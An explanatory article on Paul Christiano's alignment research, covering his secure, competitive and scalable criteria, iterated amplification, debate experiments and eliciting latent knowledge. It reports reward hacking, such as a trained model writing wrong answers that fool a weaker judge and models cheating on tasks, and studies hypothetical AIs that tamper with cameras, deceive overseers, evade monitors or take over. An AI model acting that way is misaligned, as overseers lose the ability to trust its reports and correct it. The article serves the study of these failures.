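# Paul Christiano's case for alignment as one competitive, scalable training procedure

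## What Christiano asks of an alignment method, and why

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that try to do what the people running them want. Much of the research goes into individual safeguards, such as better feedback during training, monitors that check a model's output, and tests for bad behaviour before release. Since 2016 Paul Christiano has asked for something more ambitious: a way of training AI that keeps working however capable the AI becomes, costs little more than ordinary training, and holds up even if AI systems learn the worst things they plausibly could.

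Christiano is the founder and executive director of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that develops methods for analysing the internals of neural networks. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and did foundational work there on training models with human feedback. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business.

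A neural network is a very long calculation with a huge number of adjustable values, called weights. To train it, a program runs the network on a task, scores the result, and nudges each weight in the direction that would have raised the score, then repeats this many times. In reinforcement learning, the score is called reward. The network acts, for example by writing code or playing a game, and a program or a human judge rewards it according to how well it did. AI companies train their agents this way today, "to get as much reward as they can" (Christiano 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*).

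Reward has to be something easy to measure, like a passed test or a rater's thumbs-up, and what the developer wants is usually something else. A network that scores well may have learned to pursue what the developer wants, the thumbs-up itself, or some third goal that happened to coincide with both during training. The developer can't tell which from the score. Christiano compares this to evolution, which selected humans for reproductive fitness without producing humans who set out to maximise it.

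Christiano therefore defines alignment narrowly, by motive. An AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. An assistant that buys apples for its employer, not realizing the employer prefers oranges, is still aligned. An aligned AI can also misunderstand instructions, miss side effects, or even build an unaligned successor while trying to build an aligned one. Christiano at first defended leaving such failures out of the definition partly because he considered them less urgent. After a reader objected that some of them, such as AIs corrupting human values, looked quite urgent, he agreed that a definition was the wrong place to settle priorities, but he kept the definition.

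### The argument of 2016

Christiano published the essay "Prosaic AI alignment" in November 2016. In *"Prosaic AI alignment": 10 years later*, Morgan S (2026) called it a foundational text whose way of thinking became standard in the field even as people forgot its arguments. Those arguments matter here because Christiano's later requirements for an alignment method are based on them.

Christiano's requirements for an alignment method start from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across the board. He thought developers might build it by scaling up methods they already had, without learning anything new about how intelligence works. He called this "prosaic" AGI and gave it a chance of more than 10%, which seems low now. He sketched a system in which a large neural network copies fast human thinking and is coupled to simple machinery such as memory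 and attention, with the whole system trained by reinforcement learning. In 2026 he reread his essay on prosaic AGI and judged it a good description of the present, which seems right.

If AGI came that way, Christiano said, alignment researchers would have no method ready to program. In 2016 a programmer could already write a learning program that might become superhuman with enough computing power and a lot of fiddling. Alignment proposals were still research projects whose proponents didn't yet know which experiments to run. Building the AI wouldn't supply the missing ideas either, because prosaic AGI is by definition built without new ideas.

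To show what could go wrong, Christiano imagined automated companies trained by reinforcement learning to maximise profit. While the companies are weak, their shareholders and the law can control them, and everyone gets cheaper goods. As the AI improves, the companies also get better at lobbying, extortion and manipulation, and at some point they become stronger than their owners and the police. In 2016, nobody knew how to train such a company to represent its shareholders' interests rather than maximise its recorded profit.

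Cautious developers could handicap their AI systems enough to stay in control of them. But a developer that handicaps its systems less gains an economic advantage, and if the systems are powerful enough, a few such developers could overtake a careful majority. Christiano compared the situation to nuclear weapons. He thought humanity would probably handle it, but he wanted more assurance than that because the outcome might be permanent.

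So work should start early, and in the last part of the essay Christiano argued that it can start before anyone knows the machine's design. Knowing the design in advance would speed research up by at most a factor of one divided by the probability of the most likely design. If researchers think the most likely candidate has a 25% chance of being right and they work on that one, not knowing the design slows them by at most a factor of four. That is a real slowdown, but not a reason to wait. And if alignment is easy, researchers who start early will find that out quickly and everyone can move on.

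Some researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believed that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. Christiano replied that the claim that nobody can solve the problem is very hard to establish, because it covers every possible solution. Establishing it would be valuable, he argued, because it might persuade AI developers to change their approach or to coordinate.

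### Secure, competitive, scalable

In February 2017 Christiano wrote that an adequate alignment method should be secure, competitive and scalable. He added that most research programmes were very unlikely to deliver all three.

A secure method works even in the worst plausible circumstances or against the worst plausible adversary. Christiano hoped that an AI would never respond to a bad input by actively trying to hurt people, at least while people still control the hardware and the training. He did not ask for perfect performance on every input, which no system can give. Testing alone can't show that a method is secure, because tests sample only the situations the tester thought of, so the case for it must include an argument for why it works. He wanted security partly because real attackers exist and AI progress may accelerate until there is no time to find and patch faults. He also wanted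 to guard against researchers too easily concluding that a half-justified method will probably be fine, a mistake that is harder to make when the standard is an actual argument.

A competitive method yields systems about as cheap and capable as the best unaligned ones. The extra cost of alignment is called the "alignment tax", and Christiano wants it to be low for the reason he gave in the 2016 essay: if safety is expensive, the most powerful systems will belong to whoever accepts the most risk. Governments could forbid that, but regulating one country's industry is difficult, and regulating every country's is much harder. He accepted that society would pay something for safety, but wanted researchers to make the cost low enough that society would easily agree to it.

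He also defined competitiveness more precisely. The share of resources spent on alignment, including research and the overhead of running the system, should fall towards zero as AI systems grow more powerful.

This example uses training cost as a stand-in for total cost. Suppose alignment work costs $5 million on a $100 million training run, or 5%, and $50 million on a $10 billion run, or 0.5%. The method is on track to pass because its share of the total has fallen tenfold, even though its dollar cost has risen tenfold. These figures fit an alignment cost that grows with the square root of the total, so a $1 trillion run would need $500 million, or 0.05%. A method that always takes 5% would cost $500 million on the $10 billion run and would fail.

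The formula captures whether the tax shrinks as the stakes rise, but that doesn't quite match the reason for the formula. A method with a tax stuck at 1% fails the test, even though so small a tax would hardly tempt anyone to cheat. A method whose tax starts at 90% and shrinks very slowly passes, but it would be useless in the years that matter.

A scalable method keeps working just as well when the underlying learning becomes much more powerful. This rules out many methods, such as writing a reward function by hand that roughly captures what people want. A weak agent will do roughly the right thing with it, but a strong agent will find the places where it differs from what people want, so the method breaks at some level of ability that nobody can name beforehand. Researchers then have to keep inventing repairs at the speed of AI progress, which may be very fast once AI does the research.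 Christiano asked people who expected the problem to get easier with bigger computers to explain how, since an explanation precise enough to be convincing would already be a scalable proposal.

For each demand, Christiano says that the weaker version invites wishful thinking. It is hard to tell how uncompetitive a method will be, or exactly when an unscalable one will break, and people guess in their own favour. This is a reason for researchers to aim for the strict standard, but it doesn't show that the world needs a method that meets it, and his critics have mostly disputed that need.

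Christiano expected an alignment procedure to need several parts. One would supply good judgements about what an AI does. Another, amplification, would extend those judgements to questions too hard for an unaided person. A third would keep the AI's behaviour good on unusual inputs, and he said this might take a combination of techniques. "One procedure" means that the parts together have to be secure, competitive and scalable. He would not accept a set of parts that everyone expects to fail eventually, in the hope that they won't all fail at once.

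### The case for several imperfect safeguards

Combining several imperfect safeguards is usually called layered defence, and it has respectable supporters. If two monitors each miss one attack in ten and their misses are unrelated, together they miss one in a hundred. If they miss the same attacks, the second monitor adds nothing.

Google DeepMind's safety plan is a good example. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe two lines of defence against misalignment. The first tries to produce an aligned model, through better oversight and training that holds up in new situations. The second assumes this may have failed. It treats the model as an untrusted insider, much as a bank might treat an employee with access to the vault, and relies on monitoring and on limits to what the model can reach. (The phrase "defense in depth" itself appears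 in their plan against human misuse, where safeguards inside the model and around it back each other up.)

Shah and colleagues intend their approach to cover the next several steps up in scale. They say they are not trying to be scalable in Christiano's sense, which would mean withstanding arbitrarily capable AI, and they leave novel risks from superintelligence to future work. They considered methods with stronger theoretical guarantees but found it unclear that these would be ready in time, since powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030. Their plan depends on the assumption that capabilities won't leap far ahead of the computing power and research effort that go into them. Developers could then test as they go and notice when an assumption has stopped being true. Shah and colleagues allow that progress might still be very fast in calendar time, in which case AI would have to take on more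 of the safety work.

Rohin Shah, that plan's first author, has also objected directly to Christiano's demands, which he found very hard to satisfy and did not think necessary for a good outcome. Christiano's policy was to aim for the full standard and weaken it only on finding a fundamental obstacle. Shah questioned how anyone would know they had found one. He imagined researchers working for years on a provably robust system, never succeeding and never showing that success is impossible, while the systems people built turned out robust enough in practice. Most of the researchers' work would then have been useless. Shah raised this concern because he tentatively doubted that conceptual thinking could produce the kind of firm negative result Christiano was counting on, though he granted that conceptual work had occasionally been very important.

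Christiano had two answers to the charge that he was asking too much. First, he saw no fundamental obstruction yet, and until he did, he thought there was a significant chance that the goal was achievable, or nearly so. Second, if there was an obstruction, understanding it would guide less ambitious research and help society see what it had to prepare for. The first answer is reasonable. The second doesn't really address Shah's objection, because it assumes that researchers would find the obstruction if it existed, which is exactly what Shah doubted. Nearly ten years later, there is neither a method that meets the standard nor a proof that none can, as in Shah's scenario. We don't yet know whether the rest of his scenario, in which ordinary systems turn out safe enough anyway, will also come true.

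The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, lowers the bar in a different way. He counts alignment as solved if people have built superintelligent AI agents, can safely use those agents' main abilities, have access to the main benefits of superintelligence, and have not lost control. He does not require "safety at all scales", which means knowing how to continue safely to the most powerful AI possible, or "fully competitive safety", which means keeping pace with even extremely reckless developers. The alignment tax only has to be low enough for the competition that actually exists. People could ask their safe superintelligence for help with scaling further. If it couldn't find a safe way, Carlsmith points out, humans thinking about it beforehand would hardly have done better.

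This seems right as a description of a good outcome, and nothing Christiano has written requires him to reject it. But it is harder for a researcher to use when choosing what to work on. "Low enough for the actual competition" depends on who is competing in some future year and how reckless they are, and Christiano thinks people judge such things too hopefully. Carlsmith is more optimistic about the reckless, since almost everyone has a reason to avoid losing control and may listen to evidence. But he grants that under heavy competition, solving the problem in his sense might not be enough.

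In 2026, Christiano partly concedes the point about help from AI. He expects AI to speed everything up, but he thinks its strategic and conceptual work may be polished to look good over the short term. He also thinks people may struggle to check AI solutions in unfamiliar areas quickly enough to rely on them. With months or years to spare at best, he would like some of the thinking done beforehand.

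### Existing methods in 2026

When Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, he estimated a 20–30% chance that existing methods for alignment and control would break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

Christiano worried that different approaches to alignment would fail together. Some researchers adjust training so that models generalise well, but very capable models might learn to do whatever training rewards despite these adjustments. Others build monitors and controls, which stop working once people can't recognise a malicious act even when someone points it out. Others try to detect misalignment, which helps only if people can then do something about it.

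A made-up calculation shows why this matters for layered defence. Suppose there is a 25% chance that a common cause defeats every safeguard, and that otherwise each safeguard fails independently 10% of the time. A single safeguard then fails 32.5% of the time, while three safeguards all fail about 25.1% of the time. Adding a fourth lowers the risk by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Reducing it much further would require a method that survives the common cause.

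He was also unimpressed by the hope that watching methods fail will show how to fix them. A model might try to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because doing so earns reward. He wrote that getting from there to a model that would attempt to overthrow the American government requires no conceptual surprise, only similar behaviour in a much smarter model. If the two failures are the same kind of thing, DeepMind's assumption of continuity looks more plausible, because the small failure gives early warning of the large one. But Christiano denies that this warning would also show how to fix the problem.

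Christiano gave existing methods a 70–80% chance of lasting until superhuman AI, but he had also said that modern AI systems are not aligned with human intent. When a commenter asked how both could be true, he explained that methods "break down" when they can no longer get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over. Today's models cheat on tasks, but they do useful work and haven't seized power, so by this definition the methods have not broken down. Christiano has kept his 2017 requirement that methods be competitive, so a method that keeps AI safe only by making it useless counts as broken. He added that takeover remains fairly likely even where the methods could work in principle, because developers may apply them badly. He counted this among the main arguments against a project like ARC's.

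The commenter was not fully satisfied and asked which techniques Christiano meant. The commenter said that companies mostly do ordinary reinforcement learning on tasks vaguely associated with good behaviour, and that in a recent wave of security incidents, different companies' models had misbehaved at about the same rate regardless of how much each company had invested in alignment. Christiano replied that he was including such tinkering, along with simple monitors, and just thought it more likely to work than the commenter did.

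People who work on these models also disagree about how well aligned the models are now. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub (2025), called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones.

By November Christiano's outlook seemed darker. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview for his podcast, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) summarised him as thinking that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting humans control superintelligence. This is consistent with the earlier 70–80%, which covered all existing methods together and only whether they could work in principle. But if both figures are roughly right, much of the hope lies in having several approaches, as the defenders of layers have been saying. Christiano has also returned to coordination, which a competitive method was supposed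 to make easy. In September he wrote that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take coordination within and between countries.

Christiano is mostly proud of the 2016 essay, but he now thinks it focused too much on inventing new methods and too little on scientifically understanding how AI systems learn and behave. He believes this understanding should make up the large majority of alignment work. He thinks only a little of the field's effort should go to searching for a fundamentally new method, in case the existing ones fail, and he has chosen to work on that himself.

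## Iterated distillation and amplification

A person can train an AI by rewarding good answers only if they can tell which answers are good. This is easy enough when the task is labelling photographs, but much harder when it is designing a transit system, since nobody can take in the whole plan or foresee all its effects. A city could build the system and see how well it runs, but each lesson would take about ten years. Rewarding an easier measure, such as users' satisfaction ratings, could teach the AI to pursue the ratings themselves. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, described such tasks as "beyond human scale" and proposed a way to train AI on them.

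The idea of iterated amplification is to let the AI help the person training it. The method is also called iterated distillation and amplification, after its two steps.

### The training loop

In amplification, a person answers a hard question with help from several copies of the current model. To compare two transit designs, the person might ask one copy which design serves riders better, another what each would cost, and another what could go wrong. The person then reads the replies and decides. Deciding requires value judgements, such as how much risk to accept for a cheaper system, and Christiano hoped the model would learn these along with the facts.

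In distillation, developers train a new model to give the person's final answer without going through the sub-questions. If this works, the new model is nearly as good as the person with assistants, and much faster. Copies of it then become the assistants for the next round.

At first the model answers at random and is no help, so the person works alone and the model learns to copy their answers. The person can then give the model the simple pieces of slightly harder questions, and the model learns to answer those harder questions too. The help doesn't have to be efficient. The model has something to learn as long as the person with assistants does slightly better than the model alone.

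AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, improved in a similar way, by using its network to search ahead and then training the network to predict what the search had found. But the rules of Go determine who won, while no such rules determine whether a transit plan is good. The only standard for a good answer is how the person splits up questions and combines the replies.

The safety argument is an induction. Developers start with a model that is aligned and too weak to be dangerous. Then two conditions have to hold in every round:

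- Amplification preserves alignment: a person working with aligned assistants makes up an aligned system.
- Distillation preserves alignment: a model trained to imitate an aligned system is itself aligned.

If both hold, every later model is also aligned. Developers also never have to supervise an AI much smarter than anything they trust, because the person with assistants remains slightly more capable than the model being trained.

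The loop produces a lot of thinking from very little human time. Suppose people split every question into ten, and the starting model can answer only what one person could answer alone. After one round, the new model stands in for a person with ten helpers. After two rounds, each helper stands in for a person with ten more, and after three rounds the model stands in for a tree with 1,000 people at the bottom. In every round, each training answer takes only one person's time and ten calls to the model.

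Mistakes multiply too. If each sub-answer is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, all ten are right only about 90% of the time. All 1,000 answers at the bottom of the tree would be right about once in 23,000 attempts. So the person has to catch errors as they arise. Asking three copies each question and taking the majority answer would raise 99% to 99.97%, and all ten answers would then be right 99.7% of the time, though this would take thirty calls instead of ten. But copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller. Deriving the same fact in different ways might work better.

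### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tried the loop on five toy problems. In one, the model saw a fixed rule for shuffling 64 items and had to work out where an item would land after up to 63 shuffles. This problem splits into smaller ones. For example, you can work out where an item lands after 40 shuffles by finding where it lands after 20, then where an item starting there lands after 20 more. The other problems included finding the distance between two points in a network and tracing a point in a tree back to its root.

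A hand-written algorithm took the human's place, choosing the sub-questions and combining the replies. A second network learned to imitate this algorithm so that the researchers could consult the algorithm less often. That network then generated the training answers for the main model.

For comparison, the researchers also trained a model in the ordinary way, on correct answers. Iterated amplification solved all five problems and learned at worst modestly more slowly. It needed about twice as much computation per question because it had to produce its own training answers. Ordinary training used tens of millions of correct examples, while amplification made between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the hand-written algorithm, depending on the problem. The small number of calls is encouraging because in real use each one would take up a person's time.

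Errors built up only slightly with depth, partly because the algorithm checked its work. When looking for a short path, it compared two candidates for the next step and threw out any that wasn't adjacent. It could also look up basic facts, such as the result of a single shuffle, so the answers at the bottom of the tree were always right. People working on transit plans won't have such a reliable source of facts.

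The experiments showed that the loop can learn stably and efficiently when someone already knows a perfect way to split the question. Christiano and colleagues said they had learned nothing about whether people can split interesting real-world questions, and the whole method depends on that.

### Later tests of assisted judgement

Researchers have since tested pieces of the loop on more realistic tasks. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, took 191 questions on which OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was least confident and had the model split each one into subtasks, about nine on average. The model sent its low-confidence subtasks to people recruited online, then combined all the replies into an answer. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and 10 points on factual questions that required searching. It fell by 41.7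 points on graduate-level science questions and didn't change on tests of spotting deception.

The deception result is the most worrying for Christiano's purposes. Given a conversation in which an AI might be acting deceptively, the model split up the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice. It never made a subtask of whether the AI was behaving suspiciously, so nobody considered that question. Even the gain on long texts may owe little to human judgement, since the model sent people only 0.5% of those subtasks. The experiment tested one way of splitting questions, with lay people and no training, and a person choosing the sub-questions might have done better.

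Google DeepMind has tested training with debate, a close relative of amplification in which AI systems argue in front of a judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker, unchanging Gemini model as judge. When the judge saw only the answers, the trained model soon learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, the same model also learned to write critiques of its answers and earned reward for convincing the judge that they were wrong. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the answer-only version, and stayed near its peak. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critiques closed about 45% of the gap between answer-only judging and training on the true answers.

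This is good evidence that a model can help a weaker judge supervise it. But it worked only because the researchers kept the critiques to 150 words or fewer. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead models to fool the judge unless developers restrict the debaters. A word limit is a sensible fix for one known bias, but it isn't scalable in Christiano's sense, because a stronger model may find other biases to exploit.

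The judge in that experiment was also an AI. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Debate raised the share choosing correctly from 41.3% to 57.6%, where random guessing would give 50%. Talking to a single AI adviser that argued for one side gave no improvement.

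Some questions may also stay hard no matter how finely people divide them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how much one experiment reveals about whether an AI is scheming, which experts may disagree about. Dividing a task still helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but it is unclear how often that is true of alignment research.

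### Yudkowsky's objections

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted both halves of the induction. Christiano's replies appear alongside Yudkowsky's text.

Yudkowsky argued against amplification on the grounds that a system made up of good people isn't necessarily good. Christiano had described to him a huge group of people who each work for a single day and pass messages along, with nobody seeing the whole process. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese produces fluent Chinese replies by following written rules. Since the man doesn't understand the conversation, he can't steer it, even to order the food he likes. Similarly, people who can just about learn algebra in a day might jointly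 carry out advanced mathematics that none of them understands. However decent they were, they couldn't tell whether it was serving a good purpose.

Christiano replied that he wasn't assuming that aligned parts make an aligned whole. He thought systems become misaligned when something in them optimises for the wrong thing. So he wanted to start with weak agents that don't do this, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing such optimisation, and repeat. He agreed that aligned agents could end up running an unaligned process, and said the real disagreement was about whether thinking can be divided up safely, which he hoped to settle by experiment. He identified the crux but didn't explain how a person would notice that a particular combination had introduced harmful optimisation, which was more or less what Yudkowsky was asking.

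Yudkowsky worried that distillation would produce an imperfect imitation. An exact copy of a trustworthy person would be trustworthy, and he found this the most interesting part of Christiano's idea. But copying someone exactly is harder than outdoing them. For example, it would be easier to build a Go program that beats a great master than one whose play a scholar couldn't tell from the master's. An AI that could imitate people that well would already be dangerous, and developers would need it before the method had aligned anything. A rougher copy might differ from the original in ways that nobody can see. Developers can easily check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but not that it does nothing else, such as secretly transmitting phone signals.

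Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he wasn't relying on it. The person with assistants would be smarter than the model in training, and could look for hidden side effects if they could see some of the model's internal reasoning. Developers would also need techniques to stop the model from behaving terribly on unusual inputs. He considered seeing the model's reasoning and preventing this behavior hard unsolved problems, and said that if either proved impossible he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed". The loop itself solves neither problem, so the second condition for safety depends on other methods.

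Yudkowsky and Christiano both objected to large slowdowns. Yudkowsky recalled an earlier suggestion to train a million predictors and weed out the dishonest ones, and objected to the millionfold slowdown. Christiano answered that even a tenfold slowdown was "almost totally doomed". The twofold overhead in the 2018 experiments looks mild by comparison, but it would still fail Christiano's formal test of competitiveness if it never fell.

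### Inaccessible information

Christiano finally moved on from iterated distillation and amplification because of a failure story in which a model has information that developers can't easily train it to report. *Inaccessible Information* (Christiano, 2020) calls a fact accessible if developers can check it, or if a model trained on things they can check would also report it correctly. Developers can check a model's prediction of what a person, Alice, will say. The model may predict her words well partly because it represents what she is thinking, but nobody can check a report of her thoughts, so there is no straightforward way to train the model to report them accurately.

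Alex Flint's *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* gives a simpler example, set in a world with machine learning but no Newtonian mechanics. People there train a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions. The network might predict the planets' positions accurately for many days ahead, but its owners would still not know why the planets move as they do.

With amplification, the tree of people could do the learning themselves, but what they learn would be hard to distil into a model. Suppose they speak only English and have to translate from French, using a million pairs of matching sentences. To find out how translators usually render a phrase, one person could give each half of the collection to an assistant, who would halve it again, and so on down to single sentences. The counts would then be passed back up the tree. But a good translation depends on a vast number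 of such patterns, and distillation is supposed to produce a model that answers without searching the whole collection each time. The model would have to memorise the intermediate results, which are too large to fit in its weights, or recompute them for every question, which takes too long. Ordinary training avoids this by adjusting the weights a little after each example. This keeps what helps the model translate, but leaves no chain of small questions that a person could follow.

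In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano turned this into a story about how amplification could end in disaster. An AI learns to model the physical world from a great many videos. It can then make commercially valuable predictions about events that no camera shows, such as what code is running on a computer. Finding the model took far more work than the AI can do while answering a question, so no team of assistants can redo that work in pieces. Developers who refuse to use the model will lose to those who use it. If they do use it, the AI might find a plan in which computers out of view hack the cameras and show everyone false but pleasing footage. The person and the assistants cannot tell what is happening off-screen, so they rate the plan highly.

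Christiano thought developers would be at a serious disadvantage if they relied only on facts they could check. He compared this to a company that makes every decision by testing which option scores better on an easily measured number. Its code would become unmaintainable and its customers would lose patience, because nobody would measure either problem until it was too late.

In the comments on *My research methodology*, Rohin Shah asked what had changed, since people had raised the translation problem years earlier. Christiano recalled discussing it at a workshop in about 2016, when he thought the learning might take place inside the tree and that the main difficulty would be keeping it aligned. Until mid-2017 he still found it plausible that something like iterated amplification would work without too many big changes, but by early 2018 he had concluded that it needed "more fundamental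 extra ingredients". He had moved into applied work in 2016, and he said this was largely why his views then changed more slowly. He also hadn't worked out exactly what an overseer would need to know for the system to be safe in the worst case.

So his optimism had faded before the 2018 paper came out, and the 2020 essay mostly explained more clearly a problem he already knew. In that essay he still called iterated amplification by far the best concrete alignment strategy to start scaling up, though he doubted it could be a complete solution.

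In 2021 Christiano said it still wasn't "super obvious" that amplification couldn't work, and that nobody had written very clean arguments against it. He added that Geoffrey Irving, a colleague at OpenAI who had helped invent debate, was probably never as worried, partly because Irving wanted a method good enough to work in practice. By that standard amplification may still be useful. But Christiano rejected any method for which he could tell a plausible story of disaster, so he began looking for ways to train models whose knowledge people could access.

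## Testing proposals on paper, and eliciting latent knowledge

*My research methodology* describes how Christiano tests proposals. In December 2021, he and two colleagues at ARC applied this method to the problem that amplification had left unsolved, which was how to get a model to report things that people can't check.

### The method

Christiano starts from an ordinary way of training a powerful AI, with no safety measures, and proposes a change to it. Then he looks for a story in which the changed method still leads to "egregious misalignment", meaning that the AI strategically deceives its developers and resists correction. He also looks for stories in which the method costs too much to compete. A story can be quite unlikely, as long as it doesn't contradict anything he knows about the world.

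Once he has a story, he can repair the algorithm or replace it. He can also fill in the story's details until it either holds up or contradicts itself. If some fact about the world makes the story impossible, he can rely on that fact from then on.

One proposal he tested this way was imitative generalization, which was supposed to fix the gap in amplification. Ordinary training searches through models that nobody understands for one that predicts the data. Imitative generalization instead searches for a model that a person could understand with AI help, would find plausible, and could use to predict the same data. If the data is security footage, the person should be able to predict the next frame and tell whether someone has hacked the camera.

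In Christiano's failure story, the search selects a model that simulates the world atom by atom. The model predicts the footage by reading it off the simulated atoms of the computer that stores it. A person could use this model to predict every frame without learning which atoms make up a burglar. Adding statements about burglars would make the model more complicated and no better at predicting, so the search would leave them out.

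The story turned out to be impossible, because no computer can simulate in full detail a world that contains that same computer. But Christiano repaired it by showing that the same thing goes wrong as long as the model uses concepts that are simpler than human ones and unfamiliar to people. So imitative generalization still didn't work, and he went back to improving or replacing it.

Christiano would count two outcomes as a victory. One is a precise algorithm for which he can't tell any failure story, which developers should then build and test. The other is a clear hard case, a simple situation that defeats every algorithm he can think of and helps explain why. In 2021 he gave himself a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy for which he couldn't tell a failure story. At best, he expected convincing arguments and some years in which people tried to find a failure story and couldn't, rather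 than a literal proof of safety. He also thought there was perhaps an even chance that no big theoretical insight would come and only experiments would matter.

The method is attractive mainly because it is fast. It is often easier to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to work out how it will behave in practice, and researchers don't have to wait for the relevant AI to exist. Christiano compared the method to the early days of modern cryptography, when researchers told stories about how someone might learn something about a secret and only gradually arrived at precise definitions. The comparison is a little generous, since "plausible story" still has no precise definition. He acknowledged that this vagueness was a reason for doubt.

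### The vault and the two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The vault has a camera and too many locks, traps and other devices for its owner to operate. The AI uses a "predictor", a network that takes in the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate some of these predicted videos, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted video they would rate highly.

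A complicated plan might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video would still look perfect. But the predictor must have represented the tampering, or it couldn't have predicted what the camera would show. This is the "latent knowledge" of the title, information that a model uses but doesn't report. The owner could install more cameras, but the security system could then find plans that fool those too.

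Instead, the owner could train a "reporter", a second output attached to the predictor, to answer questions like "Is the diamond in the room?" The reporter can use everything the predictor has computed. People can train it only on cases where they know the answer, and they have to hope it will also answer honestly in the others.

Two different reporters would pass this training. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's representations into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the translator finds the points where the diamond is and checks whether they are inside the vault. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the video to compute what a person would conclude from them.

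Suppose people label 1,000 cases that they can judge. In 900 the diamond stays where it is, and in 100 a clumsy thief carries it off in full view. The translator and the simulator both get all 1,000 right, so their scores give no reason to prefer either one. Then a cleverer thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and takes the real one. The predictor represents the picture, because the picture is why the camera will keep showing a diamond. The translator therefore answers that the diamond is gone. The simulator answers that it is safe, because a person watching the video would think so. An AI that searches for plans the simulator approves of will tend to find plans that fool the camera.

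Human error makes this worse. If people get 5 of the 1,000 labels wrong, the translator scores 995, while the simulator copies the mistakes and still scores 1,000.

Christiano and colleagues counted a reporter as failing only when the question was straightforward, the answer was clearly wrong, and the model evidently knew better. This let them avoid defining knowledge in general, which seems sensible because cases like the missing diamond are clear without a definition.

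### Fixes and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues described their search for a solution as a game. A "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a situation in which that training would produce the wrong reporter.

The builder might begin with better data. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool other people who are watching, and then labels the case truthfully. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. A watcher who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 will notice nothing, so a reporter that imitates the watcher will get the answer wrong. But the breaker can suggest a reporter that imitates a watcher who checks all 100. That reporter would pass training and still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

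The builder could then give people AI assistants to teach them the physics. Christiano and colleagues assumed here that methods like amplification and debate work as well as anyone could hope. The breaker answers that ordinary training may discover things with far less compute than any process that also explains them to people. For example, a more powerful version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, might take much less compute to train than a system that could also explain why each protein folds as it does. A method that depended on the second system then wouldn't be competitive. So even perfect amplification might leave the latent-knowledge problem unsolved.

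Another approach is to accept that both reporters fit the data and penalise the simulator on other grounds, such as complexity. The simulator needs a model of how a person thinks, while the translator needs only a kind of dictionary. But as the predictor grows, the dictionary may grow too, while the model of a person stays the same size. If the model of a person takes 10 gigabytes and the dictionary takes 1, the penalty favours the translator, but it favours the simulator if a much larger predictor needs a 50-gigabyte dictionary. Limiting the reporter's computing time has a similar problem, although Christiano and colleagues found it more promising because the translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done.

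In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new ideas for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). According to ARC's *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to get past every counterexample ARC had listed so far. ARC then responded to the winning proposals with new counterexamples.

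Some entrants wanted to reward reporters for varied answers. Two cases can have identical footage even though the diamond is safe in one and a thief has hacked the camera in the other. The simulator has to give the same answers in both cases, while the translator's answers differ. So developers could reward a reporter whose answers change with the predictor's internal state.

A reporter's answers can vary with the predictor's state without being true. The state is a long list of numbers, and the reporter can use it as a random seed to pick its answers. If a person watching the footage would be 90% sure that the diamond is safe, the reporter could answer "safe" for nine states in ten and "stolen" for the rest, regardless of what had happened in the vault. A person would find each of these answers believable.

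Sam Marks won a prize for a proposal based on continuity. A thief might raise a screen showing a film of the diamond, doubling his speed on each attempt. Eventually the screen goes up between two frames of the video. The simulator's answer then jumps from "stolen" to "safe", although almost nothing about the theft has changed, so developers could penalise such jumps. But a small change in the predictor's state can stand for a large change in the world. If the predictor stores its conclusions as sentences, adding the word "not" reverses the meaning, and an honest reporter's answer would have to jump too.

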